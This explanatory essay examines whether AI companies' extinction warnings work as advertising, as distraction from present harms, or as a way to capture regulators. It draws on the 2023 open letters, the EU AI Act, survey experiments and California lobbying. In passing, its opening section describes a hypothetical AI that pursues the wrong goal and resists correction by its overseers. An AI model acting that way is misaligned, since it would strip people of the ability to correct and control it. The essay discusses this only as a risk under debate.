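# AI danger warnings and AI marketing: how critics and journalists tell them apart

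## What critics mean when they call AI warnings marketing

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems also warn that such systems could be catastrophic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, citing the risk of misuse. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Companies rarely describe their products this way, and many critics have concluded that the warnings are a kind of marketing. That accusation covers several claims that need different evidence, and the people who make them agree on little else.

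The warnings concern existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers who take this risk seriously, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, reason roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Engineers train these systems by rewarding outputs they like, rather than by writing in goals directly, and cannot yet verify what the systems have learned to pursue. A system that pursued the wrong thing, and planned better than the people overseeing it, might resist correction. Other researchers worry more that people will use a capable system to make weapons, or that societies will hand infrastructure, markets and defence to software and be unable to take back control. At a Senate forum in late 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer asked his guests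 for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability of such a catastrophe, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent, according to *The AI Con* (2025) by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna.

### Hype and failed forecasts

Hype here means claims that overstate what a technology can do or will soon do, and that attract attention or investment. Bender and Hanna emphasize how hype draws money by making buyers and investors fear they will miss out unless they get in early. A manager, for example, fears that competitors will adopt the tool first. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), a paper on hype among AI researchers, emphasizes the overstatement. It treats any claim about a system's performance or capabilities as hype if the claim lacks support from experiment or rigorous theory.

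Under that definition, a claim is hype if the speaker had no good basis for it, whether or not it comes true. A founder who promises a product with no evidence behind the promise is hyping it, even if the product happens to arrive on time. An honest forecaster who gives a date, a probability and reasons for the same prediction has only made a mistake if it fails. A missed prediction is therefore weak evidence of hype on its own. It is stronger evidence if the speaker had no data, voiced no doubts, and moved the date without comment once it had passed.

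This definition is harder to apply to predictions about the distant future. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) coins "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change that keep attracting money and attention but are set too far ahead for anyone to verify now. These promises concern artificial general intelligence, a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. Many warnings of catastrophe also fit the description, but so would a careful, sincere warning about something that has never happened, since nobody can test it in advance. A company can easily exploit a claim that can't be checked today, but this doesn't show that any company is doing so.

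People can also hype AI without lying. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines words such as "agent" and "reasoning", which have a narrow technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. Companies profit when the public hears the everyday meaning, and can fall back on the technical one when someone objects. The paper attributes this to incentives and foreseeable effects, so its account applies even to speakers who believe what they say.

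### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism by journalists and academics that both relies on hype and adds to it. In a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Vinsel wrote that some critics keep the boosters' picture of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with risks: "It's as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes." He particularly blamed university researchers, who had won grants since the 1990s to study the ethics of one "emerging" technology after another.

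The standard example comes from social media. Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism", argued that technology companies had used machine learning to take control of people's behaviour. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow replied, in a passage carried by Boing Boing (2020), that this gave the companies far too much credit, and that he did not believe they had built a "mind-control ray" to sell fidget spinners. Techdirt's *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation* made the same objection to the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, pointing out that most social media advertising is so bad that people ignore or block it. When Vinsel's post appeared, Doctorow took up the new word on his blog, Pluralistic (2021), and listed mind control among its main examples.

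In a later post on Pluralistic, from April 2022, Doctorow explains who profits. Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium on the claim that their targeting changes what people do. A critic who says the targeting brainwashes people endorses that claim for free. Doctorow then gives reasons to doubt it. Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no drop in sales. Facebook ran an experiment to get 61 million users to vote and produced about 280,000 extra voters, less than half of one percent of those users. The argument depends on figures like these, because criti-hype is a fault only where the original claim is inflated. If the adverts had worked as promised, Zuboff's alarm would have been ordinary criticism.

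The critics Vinsel described were outside the companies. With AI, the company often raises the alarm itself, as Doctorow noticed by February 2021. He compared AI scientists who predict mass unemployment from their own inventions to people who boast by pretending to apologise, "seeming to confess to a sin while actually overpromising on their AI". Vinsel's term has since been applied further to companies' own warnings. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* took his post as its starting point.

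Critics who never mention extinction can also engage in criti-hype. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) examines American campaigns against software that supposedly reads emotions from faces, predicts crime, or infers sexuality. Lawmakers who hear only that emotion recognition is biased may conclude that it needs better data. Sharma wants advocates to argue instead that it cannot work at all, because facial expressions have no uniform link to inner states.

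### The three charges

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made two of the usual charges within a few paragraphs in Undark in 2023 and hinted at a third. Critics often treat them as one argument, but they are separate.

The advertising charge is the claim that warning of a product's danger advertises its power:

1. A company says that its product could cause a catastrophe.
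2. Only a very powerful product could do that, so people who believe the warning come to believe in the power as well.
3. Customers, investors and prospective staff want access to powerful technology, and fear being left behind without it.
4. So the warning brings the company sales, money or recruits.

The distraction charge is the claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI does now:

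1. Journalists, legislators and research funders have limited time and money.
2. Talk of future catastrophe uses up some that would otherwise go to present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs.
3. Repairing present harms would cost AI companies more than discussing future ones does.
4. So the talk leaves people unprotected today and saves the companies money.

The capture charge is the claim that large companies use fear to obtain rules that protect them from competitors:

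1. Warnings of catastrophe make lawmakers readier to regulate AI.
2. The large companies that issue the warnings also advise lawmakers on what the rules should say.
3. The resulting rules impose costs that large companies can bear and smaller competitors cannot.
4. So the warnings shield the large companies from competition.

These arguments depend on different reactions from an audience. Advertising works only on people who believe in the danger, or at least in the power behind it, because a customer who thinks the warning is nonsense has no new reason to buy. Distraction only requires people to talk about the warning. A week of television debate about killer robots takes time from other subjects even if every guest scoffs at the idea. Capture requires only lawmakers to believe the warning, but it also requires a particular kind of law.

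One charge can therefore be true while the others are false. If a company's warning impresses investors, but no legislature acts on it and newspapers keep covering faulty facial recognition as before, the warning has worked only as advertising. If the public dismisses the warning, but a committee devotes hearings to it that were planned for hiring software, the company has gained a distraction but no sales. A warning could also put customers off the product and still lead to a licensing law that only three firms can satisfy.

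The distraction charge depends mostly on the premise that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Calo grants that society could in theory attend to both, but he argues that money and attention are finite, and that the signatories of the 2023 statement themselves asked for extinction risk to be a "priority". His argument makes the trade-off plausible but doesn't measure it. Coverage of a dramatic danger might also bring new readers and new money to the whole subject, in which case present harms would lose no attention or funding.

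In the strict sense of "capture", a company asks for demanding rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. Calo, whose version is looser, suspects that AI companies want easier rules, and expects action against extinction to amount to vague white papers and workshops. That version belongs with the distraction charge, since the company benefits by not having to fix anything.

None of the three arguments depends on whether the danger is real or the speaker is sincere, since a true warning can also sell a product. Calo thinks most of the signatories are genuinely concerned, and Bender and Hanna allow that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing. Calling a warning hype is a different accusation. It means that the claim is inflated, so anyone who makes the accusation needs some evidence about what the technology can do. Evidence about sales, investment and recruitment is relevant to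 the advertising charge.

### Who makes the charges, and what they want

Scholars who study AI's present harms make the distraction charge most forcefully. Bender teaches at the University of Washington, and Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the institute after Google forced her out in a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call the language of p(doom) "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios". They also call it advertising, because it makes AI's builders look godlike.

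The authors contrast these imaginary scenarios with real cases. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in January 2020, after a facial recognition search wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a thief. In February 2023, after another false match, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and held her for eleven hours. Teenagers use "undressing" apps to make fake pornography of their classmates. The authors consider "AI" a marketing term and want lawmakers to stop asking about it and ask what exactly a given system automates. KQED, introducing an interview with them, sums up their view that boosters, who promise a machine-made utopia, and doomers, who fear a machine-made apocalypse, are flip sides of the same coin. Eye quotes a related complaint from the book that people who fear for humanity's future should be working to cut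 carbon emissions, while the industry is rushing to build ever larger, energy-hungry models.

The Detroit arrests show that present harms are serious, but they don't show that fewer people would suffer them if nobody had mentioned extinction. Showing that would require comparing coverage or legislation before and after the warnings. The book's low estimate of the technology also dates from late 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since. In a 2024 essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, Vinsel accuses progressive academics of a distraction of their own, because they decry technology's harms in public but choose to study hyped inventions that few people yet use.

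A second group doubts AI's abilities or the way companies describe them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that large language models are unreliable and that their makers oversell them. He still wants strict rules for AI. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and he urged the Senate to regulate AI.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is more concerned with the rhetoric. In June 2026 he began using the term "doom trolling" for AI companies telling their own customers that the products may bring devastation. *Dear AI Companies*, a companion to his opinion piece in the *New York Times*, asks readers to imagine a slick white paper from Ford warning that the company's pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about it so long as less cautious carmakers exist.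 The scene is absurd because no recall follows. Newport had in mind an Anthropic report about AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. He argues that if the companies believe such warnings, their only moral course is to stop, and to try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The dilemma does not cover a company that believes in the danger, expects rivals to build the technology anyway, and concludes that its own withdrawal would make things worse. Newport rejects that reasoning in *Doom Trolling* (2026), a PBS interview, arguing that no accepted principle of product safety allows a firm to release something harmful because another country is releasing it too. One of his readers brought up the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew of grave risks in their business and worked to conceal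 them. Compared with those companies, one that publishes its fears looks somewhat better than Newport allows, even if it keeps selling.

Newport is also less sure that the warnings are a sales technique than his slogan suggests. When PBS asked him about motives, he listed prestige, recruitment and regulatory capture, but put more weight on culture. He said people in Silicon Valley have talked about machines replacing humanity for so long that it sounds normal to them. He thinks the talk has "terrified the whole country" and spoiled what should have been an exciting technology. If so, it was poor advertising to ordinary consumers, though it may have worked on investors and engineers. He wants the companies to behave like makers of any other product by explaining benefits, justifying costs and taking responsibility for harm. He also wants outside safety checks like those governments already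 apply to cars and dog food.

Opponents of regulation rely on the charge of regulatory capture. David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom President Trump appointed as an AI adviser, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, made a similar accusation against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Both men want governments to leave developers largely free. Both also had interests of their own. Sacks made his career investing in technology companies, and Meta was giving away its models for others to download and modify, which strict safety rules could have ended.

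Safety campaigners believe the danger is real but distrust the companies that warn about it. They include PauseAI, which organises protests, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They take the first half of Newport's dilemma literally, arguing that a company that thinks its work might kill everyone should stop, and that governments should make all of them stop by law. They complain that the companies do little about the danger they describe, and that a warning that requires no sacrifice from the company works in practice as publicity.

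## The 2023 open letters and the charge of distraction

Critics made the distraction charge most loudly in 2023, in reply to two public letters about AI published ten weeks apart. The letters are easy to confuse, but their signers wanted different things, and the best-known executives who signed the first did not sign the second.

### Two letters with different signers

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signers called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. If the labs would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Existential risk takes up only part of the text. Of the four questions the signers posed about where AI was heading, the first two concern propaganda and lost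 jobs, and the last is whether to risk "loss of control of our civilization". They also asked for watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits and legal liability for harm. The first work cited in the footnotes is the paper on large language models by Bender, Gebru and others.

More than 1,100 people signed at the start, and the total later reached 31,810. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* lists Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and some DeepMind engineers. According to Fortune (2023), the executives who signed included Tesla's Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generator company Stability AI, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a smaller AI lab. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

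No lab paused, and neither did the executives who had signed. At the end of May, the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted reports that Musk was backing a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT. This counts against Musk's sincerity more than against the letter. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the letter sought to halt only training beyond GPT-4, not AI research in general. The leading companies had not signed, and most signers had no such training to pause. But someone planning a competitor had an obvious commercial reason to want the leaders to pause for six months.

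On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second letter, a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the company heads signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, as did more than a hundred professors of AI, including Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers. Musk and Wozniak did not sign. Neither did Meta's leadership, whose absence the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) specifically noted.

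The executives gave up nothing by signing. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, argued that the lack of detail attracted them because the sentence made their technology sound powerful without committing them to any action that might limit it. Altman had complained that the March letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause, and the 22-word statement had even less. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Fortune that he kept it short because long statements obscure their message and people object to small details. Both explanations could be true, but the sentence contains no date, probability or promise that an outsider could later hold against the signers, whereas anyone could see the labs ignore the March letter.

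A distraction would have hurt some signers more than it helped them. Meyer asked the climate campaigner Bill McKibben whether signing risked taking attention away from his own cause. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one of these challenges in time.

The Center headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", but several newsrooms led with the companies. Fortune put Altman in its headline, and Australia's ABC wrote in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that "the world's biggest creators of artificial intelligence are screaming in unison". The first day's coverage also included accusations that the warning was self-serving, so many readers encountered the warning and the accusation together. The Los Angeles Times quoted its own columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that "apocalyptic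 doomsaying" suited the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position. The paper also reported a complaint that the Center's funding was opaque. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at Hanna and Gebru's institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff thought the signers were bluffing, but told the magazine: "They mean well. Most of them."

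### The case that the talk was a distraction

Within weeks, the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* had made the same complaint. In a June editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, they told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Bender and Hanna made the fullest case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Besides wrongful arrests, they list discriminatory software used by landlords, courts and hospitals, and software that employers use to manage workers and cheat them of wages. They add that poorly paid contractors do the often traumatic work of labelling data so that chatbots will not produce toxic text. In their account of the distraction, corporate labs publish reports that credit their models with intelligence but withhold the data needed to test this. People who fear extinction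 cite the reports, and regulators then spend their effort on imaginary scenarios.

Bender and Hanna's best example is a summer 2023 meeting where AI executives gave President Biden voluntary commitments on "the most significant sources of AI risks". They call the commitments toothless, which may well be true. But the example supports the charge of distraction only if the White House would otherwise have obtained something tougher on discrimination or wage theft, and they do not argue that it would. Like their later book, the article underrates the technology, comparing language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls".

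*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with earlier industries that faced evidence of harm. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, begins in December 1953, when the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific findings on smoking. They chose to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became their stock answer to regulators. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI companies have a new strategy, which is to talk about a future threat so large that current harm looks small beside it, rather than dispute the evidence of that harm, and then present themselves as the only people able to control the threat. By contrast, he adds, even the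 nuclear industry always played down its accidents.

The tobacco comparison shows how odd the warnings are as corporate behaviour, but it is weaker as evidence of a strategy. Tobacco companies gave governments a reason to wait, whereas a company that says its product might wipe out civilisation gives them a reason to act. That protects the company only if governments act on the wrong thing or hand the job to the company, so the analogy assumes that the distraction worked. Kayser-Bril's own reporting also complicates the analogy. He writes that in March 2026 experts for Meta and YouTube told a court that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction, which is the original tobacco defence. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, but executives of Google, which owns YouTube, had signed it, so one company can evidently use both approaches for different products.

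Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives ever agreed on a plan. He thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

### What happened to the EU AI Act

His main evidence that it worked is the European Union's AI Act. By his account, the European Commission was concerned with documented risks in 2021. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

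Von der Leyen quoted the statement, and the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that she used it to propose a global panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. But in the same speech she called the AI Act a blueprint for the whole world and asked legislators to adopt it "as soon as possible", according to Agence Europe.

The letters played a small part at most in shaping the Act, judging by its drafting history. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when most AI systems did one narrow job, and the proposal sorted them by intended purpose, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains. A chatbot that can draft a contract or diagnose a rash has no single intended purpose. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) reports that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised European lawmakers, who responded by adding a second set of rules for general-purpose models. The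 largest change to the law therefore began with a product launch four months before the pause letter, and it put new duties on the companies whose heads would sign the May statement.

In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy made the most serious attempt to weaken those duties. Euractiv (2023) reported that they wanted developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, to follow codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. Two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had pressed for lighter rules, and OpenAI had also lobbied in Brussels. In their joint paper, which TechInformed quotes, the three governments argued that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology itself. They did not appeal to extinction, and their argument was almost the reverse of the extinction warning. It was closer to the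 view of the present-harm critics, who also locate the danger in what people do with the systems but wanted stricter law.

Against the wishes of the three governments, the deal of December 2023 kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, a level that only the largest models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, had reached. The rules for the most powerful models also cover present harms. The Act's examples of systemic risk, reproduced in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), include damage to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" as well as major accidents.

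*AI Safety* (2024) makes an academic version of Kayser-Bril's claim, arguing that the fashion for AI safety pushed the safety of people into the background of the Act. Its evidence is the wording of a European Parliament press release about the December deal, which describes a law to ensure that AI "is safe". This is weak evidence, because Parliament also promises respect for fundamental rights and democracy in the same sentence.

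In November 2025, more than two years after the speech, the Commission proposed to loosen the Act by postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Those rules matter most to the present-harm critics. The Commission said the delay would simplify regulation and help European businesses compete. In 2023, though, fear of powerful models probably helped the people who wanted to keep binding rules on those models.

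### An experiment with headlines

The distraction charge also implies that ordinary readers who hear about extinction will worry less about bias or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

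Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants of each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. The second read five about immediate dangers, the third read five about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in quality of prose. Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

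The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. The P values are adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as a sign that chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

| What participants rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (P < 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
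| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it. In the third experiment, all four groups, including the one that had just read about extinction, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

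One result from the second experiment fits the distraction charge. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was a better test because it was larger and each participant rated every harm on the list instead of one picked at random. It did not find the decline again. The reported effect and its unadjusted P value imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with the data.

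However, the study did not test the most likely form of distraction, in which stories about extinction replace stories about present harms. Participants read a few headlines once, answered straight away, and were reminded of present harms by being asked about them. Readers outside the study get no such reminder, and if an editor runs a story about extinction in place of one about a faulty benefits system, those who have not heard about that system cannot rate its danger. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that the long-term discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

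### Newsrooms, legislators and funders

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, has since withdrawn the charge. In response to the experiments, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes the opinions of individuals from the competition between campaigns to influence policy. He thinks the charge has failed for campaigns too, because since 2023 those about present harms and those about catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work, despite their reluctance to cooperate. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the essay that reproduces his post, makes the reverse accusation that campaigns about bias gave the word "safety" such a bad name with the Trump administration that officials stopped listening to warnings about extinction.

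Others still make the charge without measuring it. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, lists diverted funding and policy attention among the "direct, observable consequences" of extinction talk. As evidence, he cites the growth in annual AI research and development spending from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Most of that money is for building AI, and the figure does not show who would otherwise have received money to study its harms.

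*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) provides some direct evidence of how much news coverage each kind of AI risk received. It covers 16,312 English-language articles on the negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk came up in 7.24 percent of them. Half dealt with societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third with legal matters and rights, chiefly privacy and discrimination. These shares are rough, since a language model sorted the articles and made a fair number of mistakes, and paywalls kept many newspapers out of the sample. They are also averages over almost three years, so they could hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction displaced all other topics. Still, they don't suggest that the press had stopped covering present harms.

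American state legislators seem to have paid extinction even less attention. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read all 18 reports that state committees on AI had published. Eleven raised discrimination, but none discussed AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, a subject that came up in 48 percent of the research papers used for comparison. The committees did treat present harms thinly, but if anything drew their attention away, it was enthusiasm for AI's benefits rather than concern about extinction. Eleven reports gave economic growth as a motive for the work, and on farming the committees described benefits but no risks.

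National politicians took catastrophe more seriously. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records that four US senators published a framework in 2024 on AI that could help people build biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The best evidence for the distraction charge is probably the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with extreme dangers, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said in advance that other international processes and national laws were better suited to handling bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if heads of government give the other processes comparable attention, but they seldom do.

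President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, is evidence against the charge of distraction. It covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, had warned that same month that talk of hypothetical harms was shifting money and legislative attention. She welcomed the order as "quite comprehensive".

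The few available figures show no decline in funding. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after both letters. It gave Hanna and Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect priorities from before the letters. It is also impossible to tell from the grants what the same groups would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

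## What AI companies asked lawmakers for, 2023 to 2026

The capture charge is easier to check than the distraction charge, because lobbying leaves records. Companies testify, write to governors, endorse bills and pay for campaigns, and reporters sometimes obtain documents that companies sent to officials in private.

Economists call it regulatory capture when rules that should restrain an industry end up serving it. In his classic 1971 account, George Stigler argued that established firms often want regulation because the state can keep competitors out more easily than they can. Rules can have this effect without openly favouring anyone. A $5 million annual audit takes 0.05 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million.

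If AI companies warn of catastrophe to get rules that hold back competitors, they should support laws that burden their rivals more than themselves, in private as well as in public. They should also want those laws to cover small firms, since a law doesn't hold back the competitors it exempts. A company that simply dislikes regulation would instead praise rules in general but fight each bill. A company that expects regulation whatever it does might support a mild law to prevent a strict one, shaping the law to its advantage without needing to hurt a competitor.

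### OpenAI's request for licences

Critics' best-known example is Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, which he gave alongside Gary Marcus and IBM's Christina Montgomery, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). In written testimony quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, he suggested licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". Asked what he would do first, he proposed a new federal agency that could grant and revoke licences, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023).

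Licensing is the classic tool of regulatory capture, and OpenAI had the leading product at the time. But GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The same month, OpenAI said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. Such a threshold would not protect OpenAI from Google, which would get a licence, though it might give some protection from a start-up that grew large enough to need one. Montgomery, who spoke for IBM, a much older incumbent, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies.

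A month later, TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used internal documents to show that the company had worked to weaken Europe's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. In 2022 OpenAI had repeatedly told European officials that its GPT-3 model and Dall-E 2 image generator should not count as "high risk", according to a passage of the TIME report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). That label would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight.

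The documents damaged OpenAI's reputation for candour, but they are poor evidence of regulatory capture. The "high risk" label would have burdened every maker of general-purpose systems, so a company trying to raise its rivals' costs had some reason to accept it. OpenAI instead asked for relief that its rivals would have shared. Its two positions may even have been consistent, since GPT-3 was much weaker than the systems Altman wanted licensed.

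Congress never created the agency, and Altman stopped asking for it. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not leave American AI "slowed down". He also told the senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI faced far more competition than in 2023, including from cheap Chinese models, so a company that saw licences as a way to keep out competitors should have wanted them more.

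### What the largest companies said about the danger

Most "Big Tech" leaders have played down the fear of extinction, although a popular version of the charge is that the industry as a whole promotes it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. In June 2023, weeks after the extinction statement, Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving soon. Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven.

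These companies could have afforded almost any compliance cost, so they stood to gain most if fear of AI led to rules that only giants could satisfy. But Mark Zuckerberg apparently expected such rules to hurt him. Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers*, his history of AI, that Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore plausible only against a few specialised developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

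### Two California bills

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, an actual bill for these developers to support or oppose. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophes such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

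OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, and that the bill might drive talent out of California. Anthropic at first asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency and to restrict lawsuits brought before any harm had occurred. After he made many of the changes it requested, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain. Musk, whose company xAI trained models large enough to be affected, supported the bill. The bill spared small firms by regulating only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

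This episode contradicts the charge, at least for OpenAI and Google. Leaders of both companies had signed the extinction statement, and both companies opposed a law that would have applied to very few others. Anthropic's conduct is harder to classify because it accepted a law that would have bound it, but only after helping to remove some of the parts that most worried developers.

Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, dropped the shutdown requirement and the special liability for catastrophes. It requires the biggest companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it, according to KQED (2025), and Newsom signed it that September.

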